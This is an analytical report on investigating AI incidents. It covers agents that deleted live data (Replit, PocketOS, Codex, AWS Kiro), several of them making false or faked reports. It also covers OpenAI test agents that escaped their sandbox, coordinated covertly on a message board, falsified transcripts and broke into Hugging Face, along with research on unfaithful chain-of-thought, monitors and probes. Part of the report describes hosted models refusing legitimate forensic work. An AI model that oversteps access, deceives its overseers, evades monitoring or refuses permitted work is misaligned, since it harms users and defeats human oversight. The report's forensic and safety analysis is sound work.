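American regulators rely more on company reports than on the cars' recorders. NHTSA's 2021 standing order requires companies to report specified crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and to describe events before, during and after it. Cruise had one day to file its first report. A version of the order that took effect in June 2025 allows five days for the most serious crashes, including any in which the car hits a pedestrian. The extra time may make reports more accurate, but more than 100 Cruise staff knew about the dragging before the company filed anything, so a lack of time was not its problem.

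None of these rules applied to all three incidents, so the table shows what each record could have contributed if it had existed.

| Record | Cruise: why did the car move again? | Tesla: was Autopilot on, and what had it detected? | Waymo: how long did each car wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | No, and it might not have saved anything | Neither, only speed and braking | No, because there was no crash |
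| UN record of automated driving | When the car began its manoeuvre, but not that it had misjudged the impact | Whether it was on, but not what it detected | No |
| Crash report to NHTSA | Only if the company explains it | Whether it was on, and whatever else the company writes | No, because there was no crash |
| The company's own data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the time of each request and answer |

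Only the company's own data could answer every question, so outsiders' access to it matters. One improvement would be for a car to send a regulator a fingerprint of its crash file, computed with the kind of hash function that protects a tamper-evident log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the file's contents. But if Florida's Highway Patrol had received one on the night of the crash, Tesla could not have concluded years later that the car had never made a snapshot, and the court could have checked any copy of the file against the fingerprint.

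Without something like this, future plaintiffs may depend even more on the manufacturer for data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since further restricted access to its cars' data, and that the same recovery would be impossible after a crash today.

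## AI coding agents that deleted live data: can an agent explain what it did?

An AI coding agent runs commands as well as writing software, so it can delete a company's data. Afterwards the user can ask the agent why it acted, which was impossible with a relief valve or a relay. The agent will usually answer at once and in detail. In the best-known case, part of the answer was wrong, and it nearly persuaded the user to give up on data that a standard function could restore.

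### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications from written requests, so people who cannot program can use it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with it in July 2025. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no lock to enforce the freeze, so it existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin also had not realized that test work and live data shared a database. The agent deleted that database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

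Lemkin then questioned the agent, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces some of its answers. The agent rated the disaster 95 out of 100 and wrote that it had broken the freeze and had "panicked instead of thinking". It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

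The agent's answers need different kinds of checking. Anyone could confirm the deletion by opening the database, and test the claim about the rollback by attempting one. The agent also said it had panicked, and connected this to database queries that had come back empty. Logs could be used to check whether the queries came back empty, but not whether the model panicked.

Missing documentation can explain the agent's false claim about the rollback. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes, but the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. A model that lacks the relevant document often produces a plausible answer instead, and on many systems a deleted database can't be recovered.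 Lemkin called the claim lying, and he had already caught the agent inventing data and test reports, but the agent could have made this particular error without intending to deceive him. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, now that he knew more about AI, he thought the right response would have been to challenge the claim.

The error has been corrected, but *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, still describes the data loss as permanent.

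Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and giving the agent the missing documentation. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes saved states that include the conversation with the agent as well as files and databases. According to the guide that The Stack quoted, a rollback discards later changes to all of these. A user who rolls back to restore data without first copying the conversation may therefore lose the account of how the data disappeared, much as the staff at the Polish heat plant lost their controllers' logs.

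### Amazon, PocketOS and Codex

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem on its own. WIXX repeated the newspaper's report that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

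The two accounts are compatible, because excessive permissions explain why the deletion was possible but not why the agent chose it. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's story, adds that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer and didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made such a review mandatory. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report on the cause, so outsiders cannot determine why the agent chose the deletion.

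PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting company, Railway. The agent had been working in a test environment when it found that login credentials didn't match, and it used an access token that turned out to work on the live system too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and that Railway did not ask for confirmation.

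When asked to explain what it had done, the agent wrote that it had broken safety rules and listed them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution because some of the published details came from the chatbot itself. It also reported that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

The Codex deletions are better explained. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had deleted most of the files in a Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent, launched to review the work, had put the wrong folder in a deletion command. Shumer stopped the deletion partway through.

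Willison (2026) quotes an explanation that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux gave a week later, after the company had investigated a handful of reports. Most often, the user had granted full access and had no sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can touch. The model tried to reuse the HOME setting, which normally holds the location of the user's home directory, for a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". This account is based on a pattern in the commands across several cases rather than on any agent's explanation of itself. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand summary, says Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it.

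An agent can also delete the wrong data by choosing a target the user never approved. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI had found that the model went beyond what users asked more often than its predecessor did, although still rarely. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an example from that report. A user approved the removal of three named virtual machines, but the agent could not find them and deleted three others without asking. In a brief summary, both this failure and the earlier slip look like "deleted the wrong thing", but a check on the HOME setting would prevent only the slip.

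### One deletion, logged twice

Here is an invented deletion that follows the pattern OpenAI described, in a log that keeps only actions.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | The agent runs the project's tests |
| 10:02:38 | The agent deletes a folder and everything in it |
| 10:02:51 | The agent reports that the cleanup is finished |

An investigator could explain these lines in several ways. The user may have asked for that deletion, an attacker may have planted an instruction in a file the agent read, or the agent may have meant to delete a different folder. The next log includes the inputs and what the computer did.

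| Time | What the agent had received | What the agent did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | The user's request to run the tests and clean up, a rule against touching files outside the project, and the test instructions | Set HOME to a temporary folder and ran the tests | Ran the tests, then dropped the new HOME setting when the command ended |
| 10:02:38 | "All tests passed" | Ordered the deletion of the folder named in HOME | Looked up HOME, found `/Users/ana`, and deleted it. Full access was on, so it asked nobody |
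| 10:02:51 | No error message | Reported that the cleanup was finished | |

The log contains everything the agent read, and none of it was a planted instruction, so that explanation is ruled out. The user asked only for a cleanup. The likely cause is that the agent treated a lapsed setting as still in force. The most useful log entry is `/Users/ana`, which the agent never received. The agent's cheerful last report was false but consistent with everything it had been given.

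*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files. Where a report showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognized the harm and apologized, and 11% made false claims that the paper classes as lies. The Replit case suggests caution about calling such claims lies, since an agent can say something false because it lacks a document. People tend to post the most dramatic failures, so the percentages may not hold for failures in general.

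The same team built a file system, YoloFS, that shows an agent the actual effects of each command and lets it undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS held them back until the user could review them.

### What the log must contain

| Save this | Because it can show | Case |
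|---|---|---|
| All instructions, including the provider's and any summary that replaced earlier text | Whether a rule was still in front of the model | Replit's freeze |
| Everything the agent read, including files and query results | What it was reacting to | The empty queries at Replit |
| The model's exact version and settings, for each step | Which model acted | A deletion after an automatic change of model |
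| Each command, the folder it ran in, and the target the computer found | What the command really did | The Codex deletions |
| The result, with any error | What the agent could have known afterwards | False reports of success |
| Permissions and approvals at that moment | Why nothing stopped it | AWS |

The first row is easy to get wrong because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In a long session, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user's instruction was lost in this process. A log of the original conversation would still show the instruction, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it, when the model no longer had it.

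The model can also change partway through a task. In August 2026 a developer asked Anthropic's Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8, which ran the test that deleted the developer's data. An investigator who assumed Fable had run the test would be studying the wrong model.

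These records take up little space. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to what the model reads. Saving the model's whole input at every step means storing 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300), or about 45 million tokens. Saving only what each step added means storing 300,000 tokens, or roughly a megabyte of text. The second method works as long as the log also records every point at which the software removed or summarized earlier text.

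The log should be stored where the agent can't reach it. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex user who asked the agent to inspect old session files. The agent mistakenly ran one as a program, and an example of a forbidden command in the file deleted the user's home directory. Another user lost 417 saved transcripts while the Codex app was running, and the app gave no warning for about four hours. Sending each log entry to a second computer, as CERT Polska recommended for industrial equipment, would have kept a copy.

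When a log entry is missing, the user has to rely on the provider to find out what happened. In *On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion*, a Codex user describes losing much of a Windows system drive and searching the task history without finding the command responsible. The user asked OpenAI for the exact command, its working directory, how the computer had resolved the target, and whether anyone had approved the command. The table lists nearly the same items.

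### Running the agent again

Engineers usually find a software fault by repeating the steps that led to it. With an agent, the same steps may produce a different result. Language models often generate each token partly at random, and their output can vary even with that randomness switched off.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, even though it always chose the most probable next token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

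The answers differed because of rounding. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. To three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Such a difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but an agent chooses thousands of tokens, and one changed word in a command can change everything it reads afterwards. The engineers made all 1,000 answers identical by fixing the order of the additions, which made the model slower. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally can't control that order.

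If an agent makes a certain mistake with probability *p* on each run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* reruns is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A mistake that happens once in 100 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 reruns, and it takes about 300 reruns to bring that chance down to 5%. A single rerun without the mistake is therefore almost no evidence that the agent did not make it originally. Conditions will also have changed, since the deleted data is gone and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

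Reruns are still useful for comparing conditions. An investigator with the full inputs can rebuild the situation on an isolated computer and run it several hundred times, then change one thing, such as making the empty queries return data, and run it again. If deletions fall from 30 in 300 to 1 in 300, the empty queries probably mattered. Such a result would be better evidence about the cause of the Replit deletion than the agent's own statement that it "panicked".

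### Reasons given before and after

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts and uses it as input when choosing the action, so the chain of thought can have affected the outcome, though it may be incomplete. An account given afterwards cannot have affected the outcome, because the model writes it by reading a transcript that already includes the deletion and probably an angry question. Another model reading the same transcript could write a similar apology. The PocketOS confession is useful for checking which rules the agent had been given, but it is little help in explaining why the agent broke them.

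*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared a model's account of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced it. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that it ended in 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

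Models may have some limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. That rate is well above zero, but too low for an investigator to rely on such reports.

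### Does the chain of thought reveal the cause?

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought shows what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers corrected for random switching and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. It did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

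They also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These numbers limit what an investigator can conclude from silence. Suppose there is an even chance that a certain input caused an action, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. If the model mentions real causes 25% of the time and never mentions false ones, the probability falls only to:

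**(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%**

If it mentioned real causes 95% of the time, silence would bring the probability down to about 5%.

The main objection to the experiment is that the hints were too easy, since a model can copy a professor's answer without any working. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluator METR used harder clues that models had to work through in writing to benefit from, and the reasoning then almost always showed that they had used them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI similarly found that a second model looking for cheating in difficult programming tasks caught 95% of it when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions.

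When an agent deletes data, its reasoning therefore probably shows a plan that took several steps to work out, such as replacing three missing machines with three others. It is less likely to show a false assumption that the agent made without reasoning about it, such as the belief that HOME still pointed to a temporary folder.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it kept cheating and often stopped writing about it. More recent results are mildly reassuring, since they suggest that models have trouble disguising their reasoning on request. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports tests in which models had to solve problems under constraints such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this in its chain of thought 2.7% of the time,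 compared with 61.9% in its final answers. The larger models had more control, so this difficulty may not last.

### Finding the faulty step

Even with a complete transcript, someone still has to find where things went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Human experts marked the decisive error in each log, which was the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

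TRAIL, a 2025 test from the company Patronus AI, used 148 transcripts containing 841 marked errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on identifying both the location and type of each error. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and newer ones probably do better. Both also took the experts' labels as correct, so neither measured how accurately people do the same task.

The task is difficult partly because the right answer can be debatable. In the invented deletion, the agent could have avoided the harm at 10:02:05 by choosing another name for its temporary folder, or at 10:02:38 by checking where HOME pointed. Under the definition, the choice of name is the right answer, but many engineers would blame the failure to check HOME.

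Checking each step against written rules may be more promising than asking a model for an overall judgment. *AgentRx* (2026), from Microsoft researchers, derives rules from the tools' specifications and the agent's instructions, tests every step against them, and gives the violations to a model that picks the critical step. On 115 failed runs, it located that step more often than simpler prompting did. Investigators have since used AI systems to analyze a far larger set of logs after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

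### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

The customer may not have the agent's chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the original. Its reasons included competitive advantage and user experience. It also wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it did not want users to see such reasoning. By mid-2025 Anthropic and Google had also switched to summaries for their main models. Anthropic cited the need to prevent misuse.

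| What the customer gets | Example | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | DeepSeek R1, or another open model on the customer's own computers | None, if somebody saved it |
| A summary | Claude 4 models, from May 2025 | The summary may leave out the sentence that mattered |
| Nothing readable | OpenAI's o1 through its programming interface, at release | Only actions and results remain |
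| An encrypted copy | OpenAI's option for customers who don't let it store their data | Only the provider can open it |

Providers have plausible reasons for showing summaries instead of the model's full reasoning. Baker and colleagues' result supports the argument that pressure to make reasoning presentable can ruin it as evidence, and rivals can train their own models on published reasoning. But an investigator with only a summary has a second model's account of the first model's account, and can't see the original to check either one.

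Agents send the encrypted copy of the model's reasoning back with each request so that the model can continue from it. Under OpenAI's arrangement for customers who forbid storage, the company doesn't keep the decrypted text, so the unreadable block on the customer's computer may be the only copy. Somebody cleaning up after a deletion could easily throw it away as meaningless data.

### Reading the model's internal activity

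Studying a model's internal activity might reveal causes that its text leaves out, as it did for 36 + 59. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said that even prompts of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A coding agent may have read hundreds of thousands of words. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as PocketOS do not have for Claude. A provider could use it to study one suspicious step in the weeks after a deletion.

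A probe is much quicker. It is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that turns a model's internal activity into a score for one property, such as deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in the test scenarios. A provider can compute such a score while the model is writing, and OpenAI lists internal activation monitoring among its safety measures.

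A probe's score could therefore trigger a stop before an agent runs a command, even in an incident as short as PocketOS's nine seconds, but the operator would see only a number, without a reason. A deception probe would also have had little to detect in the Codex cases if the model had mistaken one folder for another.

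## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026: reconstructing thousands of rapid actions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person directed them. Hugging Face could see an intruder but did not know whose it was. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had received alerts about agents in the same test, but it did not connect its agents with the intrusion until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

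The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to find the limit of its models' abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them instead found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

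### What OpenAI's staff saw

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that summarizes the report. Both mention a sign that one internal team noticed in late May.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did | What else was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent is using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | One internal team notes it | The leaders who handle the July outage do not know about the board |
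| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports scanning of the internal network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Agents gained administrator access to the store the day before |
| July 4 to 7 | The store fails under heavy use. Responders find an administrator account that nobody authorized | They rebuild the store, block the known flaw and resume the tests | By July 8, agents have internet access and a new message board |
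| July 17 | Hugging Face has announced an intrusion by an unknown AI system | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | The intruders were OpenAI's own agents |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool reports unusual requests from accounts linked to the store | Staff trace them to ExploitGym and begin stopping the runs | Nothing yet points to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Files that the agents stored outside OpenAI contain Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | Hugging Face has already replaced two of those credentials |

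The responders had identified the right test and had even found the message board, so a lack of data does not explain the advice of June 27. ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour can look like the test working as intended, which may explain why the responders were not alarmed. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the situation and understood much of it, but did not foresee what agents that could share their discoveries would do next.

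The evidence on July 5 was much stronger. Responders correctly took it as a sign of a flaw in the package store, fixed the flaw and reported it to the manufacturer. Rebuilding the store also cleared the message board. But the agents still had the same tasks and tendency to look for a way out, and they found another flaw within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI says its incident detection and response leaders did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered. Its responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen a message board in May. FirstEnergy's operators had the same trouble in 2003, when each knew something but nobody combined what they knew. All three of OpenAI's alerts also fell on a weekend. The July 19 alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based.

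That last alert shows how much harm a slow diagnosis can allow. It sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

### How the two companies found the connection

Until July 20, Hugging Face had a record of the intrusion but did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies made the connection. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials that OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account where OpenAI had found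 the files.

The address was not enough to identify OpenAI sooner because attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines, which makes a company's address in a log weak evidence that the company is responsible. The matching credentials were better evidence, but neither company could have matched them alone.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system first flagged the intrusion. The system sorts through security alerts and looks for connections between them. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the training institute SANS, explains that the early signs were faint probes, each too minor to bring to anyone's attention. The intrusion ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

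The agents had been working from a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the resulting reconstruction to July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reconstruction's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13.

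This averages 2.7 actions a minute for four and a half days. A person who spent one minute on each action and never slept would be about 186 hours behind when the last one arrived, according to the queue formula for the alarm printer at Three Mile Island. Reading the whole log at that pace would take 293 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days. Hugging Face gave the job to AI analysis agents instead, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days.

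Investigators matched the recovered logs of what the agents had ordered with Hugging Face's own logs of what its machines had done. Here is an invented example.

| The agents' log | Hugging Face's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16:20:05, copy file A | 16:20:07, file A read | The agent copied the file |
| 16:21:10, copy file B | Nothing | The attempt failed, or Hugging Face did not log it |
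| Nothing | 16:22:40, file C read | Ordinary use, or an action missing from the recovered logs |

The second and third rows need a person's judgment, or at least a third record. An investigator with only the agents' log might count file B as stolen, and one with only Hugging Face's log might mistake the reading of file A for normal work.

The agents had split up and encrypted much of the material they moved, but Hugging Face deciphered most of it with the help of an AI model. An agent that encrypts something has to handle the key at some point, so the agents' logs are a likely place to look for it.

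Some of the evidence was also misleading. Lee reports that the records were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked just like malicious software. Hugging Face could not tell the harmless code from the dangerous code, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem that makes this case, recommends rebuilding over reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That is sound advice for getting a service running again, but it doesn't help a company find out which data an intruder took, which Hugging Face also had to do. It found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test.

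### Models that refused to read the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading hosted commercial models. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. A filter that checks only the text of a request cannot distinguish a responder investigating an attack from an attacker trying to improve it.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that the Beijing company Z.ai had released it only in mid-June. Running the model in-house also let Hugging Face avoid sending another company the working credentials contained in the logs.

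Others have had the same problem. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that newer Claude models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code, so Krell has stayed with an older one. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also blocked the outside investigators it had invited into its offices at first. OpenAI turned the filters off for them, which Wijk and colleagues call crucial to their work.

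Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. If providers dropped the filters for everybody, attackers would benefit too. Providers can instead check who the customer is, and Anthropic now lets cybersecurity organisations apply for a less restricted version of its best model. But applying is little use to a company already under attack. Lee and Hugging Face both advise companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The hardware may be a serious expense for a small company.

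### The outside inquiry

Researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought.

The board contained about 1.2 million entries. Agents could post only short pieces of text, so they cut each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments. After reassembling the fragments, the team counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

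It was harder to tell whether the team had the right transcripts. On the first visit OpenAI provided about 80, and then 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search is likely to confirm what the searchers already know. On the second visit the team tested the collection by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

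For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board and found about 1,200. The team drew another 100 messages. This time it traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and attributed 6 more to a particular agent, leaving 1 unexplained. If 5% of messages had come from agents outside the collection, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of them only about 4% of the time. The sample supports the team's estimate that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

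This check is one of the most useful parts of the inquiry, and other investigators could copy it. It requires a second record to compare with the first, and a sample that was not chosen because it looked interesting.

Many transcripts lacked short stretches, often because the agent's virtual computer had been reset, and some ended early. The team estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had regained administrator access to the store. The agents could therefore have changed or deleted entries, although the team found no sign that they did. In at least 96 transcripts, the team found parts that the agent itself had falsified, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A tamper-evident log would not settle this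 disagreement, because it protects an entry only after the system has written it.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the action times within the time and computing power available. Without them, investigators could follow one agent's actions in order, but could not tell whether one agent's discovery came before or after another's.

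The team noticed that agents often saw the real time by accident, for instance when a website's reply included it. These moments served as fixed points, and the team spread the actions between them evenly. If an agent saw the time *t*<sub>1</sub> at step *n*<sub>1</sub> and the time *t*<sub>2</sub> at step *n*<sub>2</sub>, the estimate for step *n* is:

**time = *t*<sub>1</sub> + (*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) × (*n* − *n*<sub>1</sub>) / (*n*<sub>2</sub> − *n*<sub>1</sub>)**

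Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 140. The formula gives 14:05 for step 120. But if step 110 was a program that ran for eight minutes, and the other steps took about three seconds each, step 120 began at about 14:09.

The team measured such errors by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within 5 minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The trials make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. As a further check, OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

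This is accurate enough to show that most agents joined the attack on July 11, but too rough to show which of two actions came first when they were close together. By the rule from the 2003 blackout, if each time may be wrong by up to a minute, the order of two actions is certain only when their recorded times are more than two minutes apart. At the average rate in Hugging Face's reconstruction, five more actions would fit into that gap. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by storing a time with every action, as the pump controller's log does in the furnace example.

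### Three accounts of why

Hugging Face inferred from the intruder's actions that it was trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same motive. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes, and the attack gained them nothing.

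An investigator could hardly have guessed this from the actions alone, because nobody would expect an intruder to break into a company over a rule that did not exist. A chain of thought can omit a real cause, but it is most likely to reveal complicated plans, and the agents' plans took days of written coordination among hundreds of them. The inquiry's account is probably the best of the three on this point, and OpenAI's blog post largely agrees with it.

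A company that believes an intruder wants test answers will guard the datasets that contain them, but agents looking for clues about a scoring program might search almost anywhere.

### When AI reads the logs

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens each. OpenAI withheld the exact figures, but if the average was 3 million, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 3.9 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work to read them. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough for a model to read all the transcripts in about ten minutes.

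The team used analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. It ran twelve searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For every match, the model wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, and wrote reports. The researchers read selected passages themselves. Over the six days, they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

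Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and often failed to point out the most important findings. Several searches produced results that the researchers did not have time to read properly, so the analysis, like the log, was too large for people to absorb.

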